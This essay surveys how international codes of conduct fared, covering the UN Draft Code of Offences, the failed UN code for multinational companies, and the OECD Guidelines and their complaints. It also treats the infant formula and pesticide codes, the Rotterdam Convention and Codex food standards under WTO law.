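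France took a position between these two camps. Its delegate, Charles Chaumont, conceded that some of the Code had no connection with aggression "in strictly legal logic". But he said the link was essential "from a practical and political point of view", because hardly anything would remain if the committee removed everything on aggression, the Nuremberg principles and genocide. He also feared that the Philippine motion would bury the Code, according to the UN General Assembly's *Draft Code of Offences against the Peace and Security of Mankind*. Colombia complained that the motion would send the Nuremberg principles to the archives. Colombia and Spain then secured an amendment that asked governments for comments in the meantime, and the Assembly passed the amended text by 74 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions.

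The committee discussed the court on 5 December. Haiti argued that the court depended less on the question of aggression than the Code did, because the Assembly had already envisaged an international court for genocide. Peru and the Philippines answered that a court without a code would have no law to apply. Röling called postponing the court a betrayal of Nuremberg and Tokyo. Bulgaria's delegate regretted the "solemn interment of international law" but voted for the postponement. The committee approved it by 54 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Sixth Committee 547th meeting* (1957).

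Röling had the better legal argument. Peru's worry about vague crimes was reasonable, since nobody should go to prison under a law that doesn't say what it forbids. But that was a reason to work on the definition and the Code together, rather than wait indefinitely for a separate political debate.

### From the 1974 definition to the Rome Statute

The 1974 definition of aggression removed the official reason for waiting, but the Code made no progress for another seven years. Barbados, Mexico, Nigeria and four other states asked for a debate in 1977, but the Assembly ran out of time. When the debate took place a year later, opponents raised new objections. Ferencz reports that the Netherlands, which had championed the Code in 1957, now called it futile to create a legal order that would exist only on paper. The US delegate said that states unwilling to accept enforcement had no need for a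 code. France proposed an amendment mentioning the old link with aggression and an international court, but the committee voted it down.

In 1980 the United States argued that the definition was too imprecise for a criminal indictment. Britain, Canada and the Netherlands also opposed further work, and the critics said a code would add nothing to existing treaties and might introduce competing wording. Most of the 61 delegates who spoke wanted some kind of code, though many wanted it to cover new subjects such as mercenaries, terrorism and pollution. The Soviet bloc wanted to keep the code in the Sixth Committee. Western states wanted to drop it and, when they could not, asked to send it to the International Law Commission, where it had been dormant since 1954. The Assembly did so in 1981. Two years later it renewed its support for the work by 128 votes to none, with 13 abstentions.

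The Commission appointed a Senegalese jurist, Doudou Thiam, as rapporteur. By 1991 it had a provisional text with 12 categories of crime, including colonial domination, apartheid and drug trafficking. It then cut the list to five (aggression, genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and crimes against UN personnel) to win governments' support. Some members regretted the cuts, according to the Commission's report, which Equipo Nizkor's *Draft Code of Crimes against the Peace and Security of Mankind* (1996) reproduces. The Commission left the Assembly to choose the legal form that states would accept most widely: a convention, a declaration or inclusion in the statute of a court.

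By then the court no longer needed the Code to supply its law, because the Commission's 1994 draft statute had an annex of crimes under existing treaties. In 1996 the Assembly referred the Code to the states negotiating the statute instead of adopting it. Four of the Code's five crimes became headings in the Rome Statute, and the fifth, attacks on peacekeepers, was included under war crimes. In 1998 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also cited the Code as an authoritative text.

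### The link and the Cold War

Ferencz blames the Cold War. Fighting began in Korea in 1950, as the Commission was discussing the first draft, and the great powers were soon accusing each other of the crime they were supposed to define. In his account, the link was a convenient way to postpone all three projects until relations improved in the 1970s. The other explanation is the one the delegates gave, that they could not finish the Code without a definition.

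The final texts are strong evidence against the second explanation. Article 16 of the International Law Commission's *Draft Code of Crimes against the Peace and Security of Mankind* (1996) makes leaders responsible for aggression "committed by a State" without defining aggression. The commentary places that question outside the Code. In 1998 states also listed aggression in the Rome Statute and left the definition for later. They agreed on one in 2010, drawing on the 1974 text. The United Nations' *Definition of Aggression* describes that text as having gained a "new life" through the International Criminal Court. Lawyers could also have included aggression without defining it in 1957, as Röling had more or less suggested.

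The timing does not fit that explanation either. The Assembly had promised to defer the Code only until it took up aggression again, which it did in 1967, when the Soviet Union asked for a new attempt at a definition. It still refused to discuss the Code in 1968. States may have been sensibly waiting for the new committee to finish, but that does not explain the delay after 1974. In 1957 the United States had wanted aggression defined before the Code was discussed, yet it found the definition inadequate once there was one.

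Delegates also gave political reasons at the time. Chaumont said that a criminal court was unrealistic "in the present international atmosphere". Israel's delegate doubted that the court depended on a definition, but he agreed that the atmosphere was wrong and abstained. During the debate on aggression itself, Nicaragua argued that any definition would be pointless until certain countries proved their good faith, according to the UN General Assembly's *Sixth Committee 535th meeting* (1957).

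But the Cold War is too broad an explanation on its own. States from both blocs voted for the postponements in 1957, so neither side was simply blocking the other. The Assembly restarted the Code in 1981, two years after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when relations between the blocs were bad again. The United Nations had grown from 60 members in 1954 to 154 by the end of 1980, and most of the new members belonged to neither bloc. These newer members had the votes to restart the drafting, but the Commission completed the Code and the court's statute only after the Cold War had ended. Governments could also reject a demanding treaty for reasons that had little to do with the rivalry, since the critics of the arbitration draft included Peru and Israel.

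The most plausible reading is that the powers did not want anyone to judge their use of force, that the Cold War made them much more reluctant, and that the link let them postpone the question without voting against Nuremberg. Better evidence would have to come from governments' instructions to their delegates, because a government with political motives had good reason to cite legal ones in public.

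The link itself probably caused some delay to the parts of the project that did not depend on aggression. The genocide convention had no such link and was finished quickly. In 1947 some delegates wanted the International Law Commission to consider first whether the convention was necessary, but the Assembly told another UN body to go ahead, and the Assembly adopted the convention in December 1948. The comparison is not exact, because genocide was easier to condemn than aggression and Korea was still at peace. Crimes against humanity stayed in the Code and were delayed with it. No treaty gave them a general definition until 1998, and governments are still preparing a separate convention on them.

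## United Nations codes for multinational companies, 1974 to today

In December 1974 the UN's Economic and Social Council created a Commission on Transnational Corporations, where governments discussed companies that own factories, mines or offices abroad. The Commission made a code of conduct for these companies its first priority. Governments negotiated the code from 1977 until the early 1990s but never adopted it. In the same period they finished three voluntary codes for the same companies in three other organisations. All three codes are still in use.

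### What governments wanted from a code

Chile's president, Salvador Allende, raised the conduct of multinational companies at the General Assembly in 1972, after the American telephone company ITT had interfered in Chilean politics. By then, developing countries had a majority in the Assembly. In 1974 the Assembly called for a New International Economic Order, a programme for moving wealth and economic power towards poorer countries. The programme included a code for transnational companies.

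Sauvant (2015), in *The Negotiations of the United Nations Code of Conduct on Transnational Corporations*, gives a participant's account of what followed. He worked for the UN centre that served as the Commission's secretariat, and he later interviewed many of the negotiators. The centre worked hard for an agreement, so his view that agreement was once within reach may be too hopeful.

As he describes it, governments came to the talks for opposite reasons. Developing countries received foreign investment but made only about 2 per cent of the world total themselves in the early 1980s. They wanted international rules for companies but not for themselves. Western governments already had rules on investment among themselves. They worried about their companies' property in developing countries, where nationalisations had peaked, and wanted host governments to promise fair treatment. They also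 hoped an agreed code would quieten criticism of multinationals at home. The Soviet Union and its allies supported the developing countries, partly to embarrass the West, and insisted that a code exclude their own state-owned firms.

Even the title was a compromise. The Assembly had asked for a code "for" transnational corporations, but the negotiators called their draft a code "on" them, which left open whether it would also set rules for governments.

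### The deadlock over international law

A working group chaired by Sten Niklasson of Sweden held 17 sessions between January 1977 and May 1982. Niklasson recalled resolving some disputes by inviting a few key delegates to a remote Swedish castle and keeping them there until they compromised. The group had drafted most of the companies' duties by 1981, according to the United Nations' *International framework for transnational corporations* (1992). These included respecting human rights and disclosing their finances. Western governments could accept these duties because they had already accepted similar ones elsewhere. By 1982 the group had agreed on about two-thirds of the draft's 71 paragraphs.

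Most of the remaining disputes concerned what host governments owed companies. The negotiators also had not decided whether the code would be binding, so they wrote "should/shall" throughout. Developing countries wanted the code to bind companies but not themselves, and Western governments did not want it to bind companies.

But legal form alone does not explain the failure. Sauvant says negotiators tacitly expected a voluntary code. In 1975 the US Secretary of State, Henry Kissinger, offered to work for agreed principles but ruled out a binding treaty in the near future. In 1985 the Commission's expert advisers, who came from business, trade unions, universities and campaign groups, assumed the code would be voluntary. They wrote compromise wording for the main open points, but governments still did not agree.

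The dispute over international law was harder to settle. Western governments held that customary law guaranteed foreign investors a minimum standard of treatment, regardless of the host country's own laws. Developing countries objected that they had no part in making this law. Latin American governments followed the Calvo doctrine, named after a nineteenth-century Argentine jurist, under which a foreign company gets the same treatment as a local one and takes its disputes to local courts.

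A voluntary code mattered in this dispute because lawyers could cite it as evidence of what states accept as law. Developing countries would have conceded that the minimum standard existed if they had accepted a code that mentioned it. Leaving it out would have meant that Western governments helped to weaken a rule they regarded as settled, which is close to what the UN Secretariat had warned about in 1947. American officials also feared that US courts might use even a voluntary code against companies.

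The draft that the United Nations (1983) printed after that year's spring session shows the deadlock in square brackets, which mark words that not all delegations had accepted. Under paragraph 48, a company "should receive [fair and] equitable [and non-discriminatory] treatment" according to the laws of each country where it operates. Delegations had not chosen between "under" and "in accordance with" those laws. The sentence also has three alternative endings, each in brackets. The first refers to obligations to which governments "have freely subscribed", the second reads "[consistent with their international obligations]", and the third reads "[consistent with international law]". The first ending would require a government to give a company the treatment provided by local law and the government's own agreements. The third would add whatever customary international law required, including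 a standard that the government might deny existed.

The draft has four complete versions of its paragraph on nationalisation. In one, the state pays "adequate" compensation, taking account of its own laws, and its own courts settle any dispute. Another requires "prompt, adequate and effective" payment at fair market value in a currency the company can convert. The paragraph on companies' freedom to take profits out of a country has only one alternative, "[To be deleted]".

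Governments split in the same way over a body to oversee the code. Each side wanted strict supervision of the other side's duties and little of its own. Western governments feared that the Commission would gradually become a tribunal for their companies. One bracketed clause let the Commission explain what the code meant in an actual situation but barred it from drawing conclusions about anyone's conduct. Here too, the alternative was to delete the clause.

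### The opponents' case

*Multinationals* (1982), published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research organisation, opposed the UN codes altogether. It argued that multinationals brought poor countries capital, technology and trained managers, and that heavy regulation would drive this investment away when foreign aid was already shrinking. It also denied that the General Assembly had any legal right to direct the writing of codes for companies, and it objected to the exemption the Soviet Union wanted for state-owned firms.

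Making the code voluntary did not remove these objections. The paper quoted a business lobbyist who suspected that developing countries would accept a voluntary code only in return for concessions on its content. A finished code, even a non-binding one, might also encourage other UN agencies to regulate business. The International Chamber of Commerce had said that a balanced code must be non-binding, cover public and private companies equally, treat foreign firms like local ones, and commit governments to international law and to their contracts.

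The objection to the Soviet exemption was sound because a state-owned company can bribe an official or pollute a river as easily as a private one. Collins (1990), in *Codifying Corporate Accountability*, says governments solved the problem by covering companies under public, private and mixed ownership, but Sauvant says they never formally resolved it. The legal objection was weaker, because the UN Charter lets the Assembly make recommendations on economic matters. Nobody can really test the claim about investment, because the code never came into use.

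Collins, a consultant to an international federation of consumer groups, argued for adopting the code, saying it would help countries with few laws of their own. For example, a company would have to tell a government if another country had banned its product as unsafe. She also quoted a former vice chairman of Hilton International, who remembered staff abroad asking to bend the company's principles because competitors had none. Seymour Rubin, who had represented the United States on the Commission, also favoured the code but told Congress he did not expect it to make "a tremendous amount of difference".

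### How the talks ended

Formal progress stopped after 1983. By then Mexico's debt crisis had begun to spread, banks were lending less to developing countries, and those countries' governments were starting to compete for foreign investment. Nationalisations fell from 83 in 1975 to one in 1985, according to figures Collins reports from the head of the UN centre. Margaret Thatcher's government in Britain and Ronald Reagan's in the United States had little interest in guidelines for business.

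Western governments could also get what they wanted from bilateral investment treaties, in which two countries promise to protect each other's investors. Those investors can usually take a host government to international arbitration. The treaties bind governments and mostly impose no obligations on companies. Sauvant counts 131 of them by 1980, 371 by the end of the 1980s and 1,862 by the end of the 1990s, and believes they hastened the code's demise. Most were signed after the talks had failed, so the treaties cannot have been the main cause, but by the late 1980s Western governments could see they had an alternative.

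In January 1990 the officers running the talks considered suspending them, or submitting the draft for adoption as either a binding or a non-binding text. They decided instead to finish by July with only minor changes to the draft, according to the United Nations' *Progress made in the work on the code of conduct* (1991). Western governments then listed seven subjects on which the draft needed more work. Negotiators settled two of the hardest points, interference in domestic affairs and compensation, although the compensation deal depended on finding acceptable wording about international law.

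That May the Mexican chairman, Miguel Marín Bosch, asked Western delegations for wording they could accept on every unresolved point, and put that wording into the draft. Most of it came from the British and American delegates. Their governments still rejected the draft, which he recalled "did not smell right" to them. He sent the draft to the Economic and Social Council, which passed it to the General Assembly. In December the Assembly unanimously found that there was "substantial understanding" on the draft's contents and asked its president to arrange more consultations.

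Three months later the US government cabled its embassies that the code was "a relic of another era". It asked diplomats to quietly build support for ending the talks, and to approach officials who dealt with investment rather than those who dealt with the UN. At the final consultations in July 1992, neither developed nor developing countries wanted to continue. The Economic and Social Council took note of this result a year later.

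Two governments rejected Marín Bosch's draft even though it used their own wording, which is the best evidence that by 1990 they objected to having any code at all. They may not have been the only obstacle, because developing countries never said whether they would have accepted the Western wording, and Sauvant doubts that the Latin American countries would have.

### The technology code

Meanwhile, the UN Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD), which deals with trade and poorer countries' economies, had been working on a code for the transfer of technology. It was to cover the terms on which companies sell or license patents, machinery and know-how. The drafters of the main UN code expected the technology code to be adopted, and left blanks in their own text for the number and date of the resolution adopting it.

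Raghavan (1985), in *United Nations*, reported from Geneva how the talks broke down. One chapter listed restrictive practices that buyers and sellers should avoid. Western countries did not want the list to apply between a parent company and its subsidiary. The developing countries refused because multinationals controlled most of the technology that crossed borders, so the exemption could have removed much of what the chapter was meant to cover. Negotiators tried a compromise that would have allowed these practices within a company if they complied with the host country's laws and declared development policies. Sources among the developing countries told Raghavan that Britain, the Netherlands and the United States would not accept this, though he does not give those governments' side.

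The delegates gave up at four in the morning on Saturday 1 June. They agreed only to send the draft to the General Assembly, which could reopen the talks. The Assembly never adopted it. One participant predicted that developing countries would pass their own laws, and that companies might one day want an international code to resolve conflicts between those laws.

### Three codes that governments did adopt

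The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members were mostly rich industrial countries, adopted its Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises in 1976. The International Labour Organization (ILO), in which employers and trade unions vote alongside governments, adopted a declaration on companies' employment practices in 1977. Governments negotiated principles in UNCTAD on restrictive business practices, such as cartels and the abuse of a dominant position, and the General Assembly adopted them in 1980.

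| Code | Who can bring a problem to its international body | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| OECD Guidelines, 1976 | Governments, business and trade unions from the start; campaign groups since 2011 | Governments have revised the text several times, most recently in 2023 |
| ILO Tripartite Declaration, 1977 | Governments, employers and trade unions | The ILO has updated the text, but requests to interpret it largely stopped in the early 1990s |
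| UNCTAD principles, 1980 | Governments only | Governments have left the text alone, and UNCTAD staff have used it to promote national competition laws |

Sauvant says governments negotiated each of these three codes in less than a year and a half. He counts the UNCTAD principles from the opening of the formal conference, although experts had started on the subject in 1973. Governments treated companies' duties as voluntary in all three codes. The ILO's worker representatives asked for a binding convention in 1976 but did not get one.

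Each code also offered something to the governments that had to accept it. OECD members adopted the Guidelines together with commitments on how they would treat each other's companies. The UN negotiators attempted the same bargain, but the OECD countries already agreed about property and courts. The UNCTAD principles gave developing countries a standard to use against cartels and dominant foreign companies. Western governments hoped they would also weaken state monopolies in developing countries and spread Western ideas about competition. Trade unions in Europe and North America, worried about jobs moving abroad, pressed friendly governments to act.

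Once governments had adopted the OECD and ILO texts, the unions had less reason to push for a UN code. One trade unionist who took part in the talks later called the OECD Guidelines a "pre-emptive strike" against the UN code. The four results are therefore not independent of one another.

UN negotiations stalled even on a narrow subject, bribery. The United States proposed a treaty against it, and talks began in 1976. Other governments showed little interest, and the General Assembly took no action on the draft it received in 1979. The OECD later produced a binding convention against bribery, which entered into force in 1999. The General Assembly adopted a treaty against corruption in 2003.

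### How a complaint under the OECD Guidelines works

In 1977 trade unions and governments began taking disputes to the OECD committee in charge of the Guidelines. The first concerned the American company Raytheon, which had closed a Belgian subsidiary without giving the staff the notice and compensation that Belgian law required. The committee could use a case to explain what the Guidelines meant, but it could not rule on a company's conduct.

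In 1979 OECD members decided to set up National Contact Points, government offices that promote the Guidelines and help to resolve complaints. The Guidelines remain voluntary for companies, but a separate, binding OECD decision requires each participating government to run an office. Since 2000 any interested party has been able to complain. The office normally decides within about three months whether a complaint deserves further examination. If it does, the office offers to mediate, but the company may refuse. When the case closes, the office must publish a statement. If there is no agreement, the statement usually contains recommendations, and some offices also say whether the company broke the Guidelines. The offices cannot fine anyone or order compensation.

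In December 2008 the campaign group Survival International complained to the British contact point about Vedanta, a mining company listed in London. Vedanta planned to mine bauxite on a hill in eastern India that the Dongria Kondh people consider sacred. The two sides did not reach a mediated settlement. In September 2009 the contact point found that Vedanta had not consulted the Dongria Kondh adequately, and recommended that it do so. The company rejected the findings. In August 2010 the Indian government refused the forest clearance that the mine needed. The British statement may have added to the pressure on Vedanta, but the contact point had no legal power to stop the mine.

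The OECD committee dealt with only 30 cases up to the end of 1999, and in the 1990s the Guidelines seemed close to dead. The contact points then received about 300 complaints between 2000 and 2013, nearly all from trade unions and campaign groups. By the early 2020s the OECD's total had passed 600 complaints, and about fifty governments had a contact point. Sauvant credits the unions and campaigners with keeping the Guidelines alive, and the jump in complaints after the 2000 reform supports his view. The reform probably wasn't the only reason for the jump, since public criticism of multinationals was growing again by then and many companies were writing their own codes. The number of complaints shows that people use the procedure, but not how often companies change their conduct.

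The other two codes had weaker procedures. By 1994 the ILO had received more than 50 requests to interpret its declaration, but it took up only a handful, mostly because the others fitted better under its binding conventions. Under the UNCTAD principles, the overseeing body must not "act like a tribunal". UNCTAD staff made more progress by writing a model law and training officials, and about 80 countries had competition laws by 2001. Some of these countries were responding to the European single market or the collapse of central planning, so it is hard to say how much the principles contributed.

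### From the UN Norms to a proposed treaty

In August 2003 a UN panel of human rights experts approved a more demanding text, the Norms on the Responsibilities of Transnational Corporations, which said that companies "shall" respect a long list of rights, accept UN monitoring and compensate the people they harmed. Business organisations objected that human rights law binds states rather than companies. In April 2004 the governments on the Commission on Human Rights said that they had not asked for the Norms and that the text had no legal standing.

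The UN Secretary-General then appointed John Ruggie, a political scientist at Harvard, to study the problem. Ruggie set the Norms aside and spent six years consulting governments, companies and campaigners. His Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights restate governments' duty to protect people from abuse by companies and call for victims to have access to a remedy. Under the Principles, companies also have a responsibility to respect human rights, which Ruggie based on society's expectations rather than a new legal obligation. They should carry out human rights due diligence, which means looking for harm in their own operations and among their suppliers, acting to prevent it, and reporting on what they have done.

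The Human Rights Council endorsed the Principles without a vote in June 2011. Governments had commented on Ruggie's drafts but did not negotiate the wording line by line, so they had no chance to put disputed passages in brackets. OECD members added a chapter on human rights to their Guidelines the same year. France made due diligence compulsory for its largest companies in 2017, and Germany passed a similar law in 2021. The European Union adopted a directive in 2024, then agreed in December 2025 to restrict it to far fewer companies, before any company had to comply. The Principles have survived, and national laws now include parts of them, but governments are still arguing about how much to require of companies.

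Some governments wanted a treaty as well. In June 2014 Ecuador and South Africa persuaded the Human Rights Council to open negotiations. The vote was 20 to 14 with 13 abstentions, and the United States and the Council's EU members voted against. The resolution excluded purely local businesses, which revived the old dispute about which companies the rules should cover. Later drafts covered all businesses. The drafts would require states to pass laws on due diligence and on compensation for victims, but would not bind companies directly.

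In *Looking Back, Looking Ahead* (2016), an article published by the Institute for Human Rights and Business, Sauvant advised the negotiators to pursue narrower agreements and stronger follow-up for existing voluntary codes. He thought that one treaty covering the whole field was probably too ambitious unless some event forced governments to act.

The treaty's supporters also have less to bargain with than the developing countries had in 1977. Western governments then wanted protection for their investors and were prepared to discuss duties for companies in return. Thousands of investment treaties now give them that protection. The working group had met eleven times by the end of 2025, and governments were still negotiating the text in 2026.

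## Health, food and pesticide codes that national law took up, from 1981

While UN negotiators argued over a code for all multinational companies, governments in two other UN bodies wrote codes for single products. The World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states vote, adopted one on infant formula in 1981, and the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) adopted one on pesticides in 1985. Neither body could punish a company. Many governments later wrote parts of the infant formula code into national law, and a treaty took over part of the pesticide code. In 1995 a trade agreement also gave legal weight to voluntary food standards that governments had been writing since the 1960s.

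### Regulation or recommendation

In the 1970s campaigners accused Nestlé and its competitors of persuading mothers in poor countries to give up breastfeeding. Many mothers mixed formula with unsafe water or diluted it to make it last, and their babies fell ill. American campaigners began boycotting Nestlé in 1977. In 1979 WHO and UNICEF, the UN children's agency, brought about 150 people from governments, companies and campaign groups to Geneva. The participants agreed by consensus that there should be an international code, according to WHO's *International Code of Marketing of Breast-milk Substitutes* (1981).

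In May 1980 the Assembly asked WHO's Director-General to draft the code and explain the legal implications of adopting it as a regulation or as a recommendation. Under article 21 of WHO's *Constitution*, the Assembly can adopt regulations on a few subjects, including the advertising and labelling of "biological, pharmaceutical and similar products" in international trade. A regulation binds every member state that does not reject it or enter a reservation by a deadline. Under article 23 the Assembly can make non-binding recommendations on any health matter. A regulation might have faced a legal challenge, because it is debatable whether formula is "similar" to a medicine. Much of the draft also dealt with hospitals and health workers, which article 21 does not obviously cover.

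In January 1981 the Executive Board, a smaller body that prepares the Assembly's decisions, unanimously proposed a recommendation, although some members would have preferred a regulation. Torbjørn Mork, the Norwegian official who presented the draft, told the Assembly that the Board thought a unanimous recommendation could be more persuasive than a regulation that some governments opposed.

The full Assembly adopted the code on 21 May 1981 by 118 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions. The United States cast the only vote against, and Argentina, Japan and South Korea abstained, according to a note to the *Assembly Resolution on a Code of Marketing of Breastmilk Substitutes* (1981). The Reagan administration objected that the code would restrict free speech and competition. The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (1)* (1981) gives a count of 93 to 3 with nine abstentions, probably from a committee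 vote the day before. Chad and Bangladesh voted no in that round to protest against the shortening of the debate.

A regulation might not have achieved much more. The United States could have rejected it, and most other governments would still have needed national laws to apply it to companies. The 1981 resolution urged them to pass such laws anyway. The Board's choice probably mattered most in countries that would not have rejected a regulation by the deadline, because campaigners there could have cited a binding obligation.

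### What national laws added

The Philippines put much of the code into law in 1986, when President Corazon Aquino issued the Milk Code by executive order. Twenty years later the health department wrote stricter rules, including a complete ban on advertising formula for children up to the age of two. The department relied partly on later World Health Assembly resolutions that had extended the code. Manufacturers sued. In October 2007 the Supreme Court held that the 1981 code had legal force in the Philippines because the Milk Code had incorporated it. But no Philippine law had adopted the later resolutions, so they remained recommendations. The court struck down the advertising ban and upheld most of the other rules.

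By March 2024, 146 of WHO's 194 member states, accounting for 91 per cent of the world's births, had legal measures covering at least part of the code (Dairy Business MEA, *WHO report highlights gaps in implementation of Breast-Milk Substitute marketing regulations*, 2024). In 33 of them, the measures were "substantially aligned" with the code. The other 48 member states had none, and Ukraine had repealed its measures.

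WHO and UNICEF compile these counts with the International Baby Food Action Network (IBFAN), a federation of campaign groups. The earlier figures below come from UN News' *Most countries lack adequate laws to protect and promote breastfeeding* and from *Breastfeeding and the International Code of Marketing of Breastmilk Substitutes*, a brief by the Global Breastfeeding Collective, which UNICEF and WHO lead.

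| Year of count | Countries with any legal measure | Countries in the strongest group |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 103 | 37 |
| 2016 | 135 | 39 |
| 2018 | 136 | 35 |
| 2024 | 146 | 33 |

The slight fall in the last column may reflect a change in scoring rather than a drop in the number of countries with strong laws. IBFAN's *Breastfeeding Advocacy Toolkit* explains that the three organisations introduced a new scoring system in 2020. They now check each country's laws against a longer list and give a score out of 100. A country needs at least 75 to count as substantially aligned, and voluntary agreements with companies earn no points. The strongest group has grown since the new system began, when it had only 25 countries.

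Progress is uneven between regions. In February 2026, 10 countries in WHO's Western Pacific region still had no legal measures and 8 were substantially aligned, according to WHO's *Breastfeeding for a sustainable start in life* (2026).

### Who monitors the companies

The code makes governments responsible for monitoring and asks companies to check their own marketing. Campaign groups and health workers are supposed to report violations to the company and the authorities. Governments report to WHO every year on the laws and other measures they have adopted, and the Director-General reports to the Assembly every two years. WHO does not rule on complaints against companies.

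In 2018, 71 countries had laws that required monitoring, but few reported that the monitoring was working, according to the Global Breastfeeding Collective. Campaigners do much of it instead. IBFAN's member groups collect advertisements, labels and gifts that break the code and publish the results. National law can give this evidence a use it wouldn't have under the code alone. In India, a 1992 law lets government-authorised child-welfare organisations file criminal complaints against companies.

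Violations collected by campaigners prove that companies break the code, but surveys are better for measuring how often. WHO and UNICEF commissioned a survey of 8,500 parents and pregnant women in eight countries, and more than half reported seeing or receiving formula marketing, much of it contrary to the code. TRT World's *Baby formula milk makers still using 'unethical' marketing techniques* puts the share among women at 97 per cent in China, 92 per cent in Vietnam and 84 per cent in the United Kingdom. Vietnam banned advertising of formula for children under two in 2012, but companies can still advertise milk for older children under the same brand names, which is one likely reason for its high figure.

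Compliance also varies between companies. In 2021 the Access to Nutrition Initiative, a foundation that rates food companies, judged Danone's marketing to be 68 per cent in line with the code and Nestlé's 57 per cent, while three leading companies in China scored zero.

### Effects on marketing and breastfeeding

Other differences between countries make the effect of a law hard to isolate. For *Violations of the International Code of Marketing of Breast Milk Substitutes* (1998), Anna Taylor interviewed randomly selected mothers and health workers in Bangkok, Dhaka, Durban and Warsaw. About a quarter of the mothers in Bangkok had received free samples of formula, bottles or teats, compared with one of several hundred in Dhaka. Bangladesh had a law and Thailand had only a voluntary code, but companies also had less to gain from giving out samples in Dhaka, where fewer families could afford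 formula.

Víctor Aguayo and colleagues (2003), in *Monitoring Compliance with the International Code of Marketing of Breastmilk Substitutes in West Africa*, surveyed clinics and shops in Burkina Faso, which had a law on this marketing, and Togo, which had none. They found violations in both countries, and about nine in ten of the health workers had never heard of the code, which limits what a law can do in clinics.

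The best evidence about breastfeeding itself comes from trials of free samples. *Commercial Hospital Discharge Packs for Breastfeeding Women* (2000), a review by Angela Donnelly and colleagues, pooled nine randomised trials with 3,730 women in North America. Women given a formula company's gift pack when they left hospital were less likely to breastfeed exclusively than women given a different pack or none. Among women already using some formula, the packs did not seem to lead to an earlier end to breastfeeding.

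The evidence on advertising is weaker. Katherine Foss and Brian Southwell compared the number of formula advertisements in an American parenting magazine with national breastfeeding rates from 1972 to 2000. According to the Global Breastfeeding Collective's summary, rates generally fell after years with more advertisements. The study covered only one magazine in one country, and something else, such as changes in women's employment, could have affected both advertising and breastfeeding.

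Evidence on the effects of whole laws comes mostly from comparing countries. WHO's latest status report, *Marketing of breast-milk substitutes* (2026), covers 194 countries and finds that stronger laws are associated with higher rates of exclusive and continued breastfeeding. The selection problem applies here as it did to the dairies. A government that passes a strict formula law may also pay for maternity leave and train midwives, and it may face less opposition if most mothers already breastfeed.

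The share of babies worldwide who receive only breast milk for their first six months rose from about 37 per cent in 2012 to over 47 per cent, according to allAfrica's *Mothers Still Lack Support to Breastfeed, UN Warns*. Formula sales more than doubled in the four decades after 1981. Given the hospital trials, laws against free samples probably help where officials enforce them, but nobody has shown how much of the rise in breastfeeding is due to the code.

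### The pesticide code and prior informed consent

In the early 1980s companies could export pesticides that their own governments had banned, often to countries that had no means of testing them. FAO's member governments adopted the International Code of Conduct on the Distribution and Use of Pesticides in November 1985. It covers testing, labelling, packaging and advertising. Before the vote, delegates dropped a rule of "prior informed consent" that had been in a late draft. Under this rule, nobody should export a banned pesticide to a country until that country's government had been told of the ban and agreed to the import.

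Developing countries and campaigners in the Pesticide Action Network kept pressing for prior informed consent, and FAO added it to its pesticide code in 1989. The UN Environment Programme added the same rule to its guidelines on the chemicals trade, and the two organisations ran a joint voluntary procedure. A group of experts chose which chemicals it covered. Officials then sent each country a summary of the risks, asked whether it would accept imports, and circulated the answers to exporting countries.

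In 1992 governments at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro called for a binding version by 2000. They negotiated the Rotterdam Convention between 1996 and 1998 and adopted it in Rotterdam on 10 September 1998. It entered into force in 2004, beginning with the 27 chemicals already in the voluntary procedure. The negotiations took two years, compared with about 15 for the UN code for multinationals. The years under the voluntary procedure probably helped, because officials and companies already knew how much of a burden it would be. The treaty's requirements were also lighter, since it doesn't ban any chemical and each country still decides what to import.

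Endosulfan, an insecticide that farmers sprayed on cotton and other crops, went through the treaty's procedure as follows:

1. A government that bans or severely restricts a chemical to protect health or the environment must notify the secretariat. The European Union decided to withdraw endosulfan in 2005, and several West African countries later banned it too.
2. A committee of experts reviews a chemical once it has valid notifications from at least two regions of the world. It recommended listing endosulfan and drafted a guidance document on the risks.
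3. The parties decide by consensus. India, a major producer, blocked the listing in 2008, but the parties agreed to it in June 2011.
4. Each party then had nine months to say whether it would accept imports, refuse them or accept them under conditions. A country that refuses must also stop domestic production for its own use and apply the refusal to every exporting country, so that it can't use the procedure to protect its own factories.
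5. The secretariat circulates the answers, and exporting countries must make their companies respect them. If a country never answers, exporters generally may not ship the chemical there unless it has already registered or used it, or explicitly agrees.

The treaty adds most to the voluntary procedure at the last step, because an exporting government now has a legal duty to stop a shipment that the importer has refused. At the third step, the treaty made it harder to add a chemical, because a single party can now block an addition that experts could have made under the voluntary procedure without asking every government. The experts have recommended listing chrysotile, the most widely used form of asbestos, since the mid-2000s, but a few countries have blocked it at one conference after another, most recently in 2025. Another form of asbestos, crocidolite, is on the treaty's list because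 it was already in the voluntary procedure.

The treaty absorbed only this procedure, and the rest of the pesticide code survived alongside the treaty. FAO revised the code in 2002 and 2013, and WHO now endorses it.

Some of the clearest evidence that pesticide rules save lives comes from national bans. *The Impact of Pesticide Regulations on Suicide in Sri Lanka* (Gunnell et al., 2007) examined suicide rates from 1975 to 2005. Sri Lanka had stopped importing the pesticides that WHO classed as most toxic by 1995, and it banned endosulfan in 1998. There were about 20,000 fewer suicides in 1996–2005 than in 1986–1995, and the fall did not match trends in unemployment, alcohol sales or the civil war. Sri Lanka acted before the Rotterdam Convention was in force, but it used WHO's classification of pesticides, which is only a recommendation.

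### Codex standards in trade law

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which FAO and WHO created in the early 1960s, writes international food standards, such as the maximum amount of a drug that may remain in meat. Governments were free to ignore these standards. They gained a reason to follow them in January 1995, when the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on food safety and animal and plant health entered into force, because the WTO can authorise trade sanctions.

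The WTO agreement requires governments to base their food safety rules on international standards and names Codex as the source for food. If a country's rule conforms to a Codex standard, WTO judges presume that the rule is lawful. A government may set a stricter rule if it has a scientific justification, normally a risk assessment. Codex standards remain voluntary, but a government that departs from one may have to defend its rule in a trade dispute. The European Union's AI law is somewhat similar in that it lets developers rely on a voluntary code to show that they comply.

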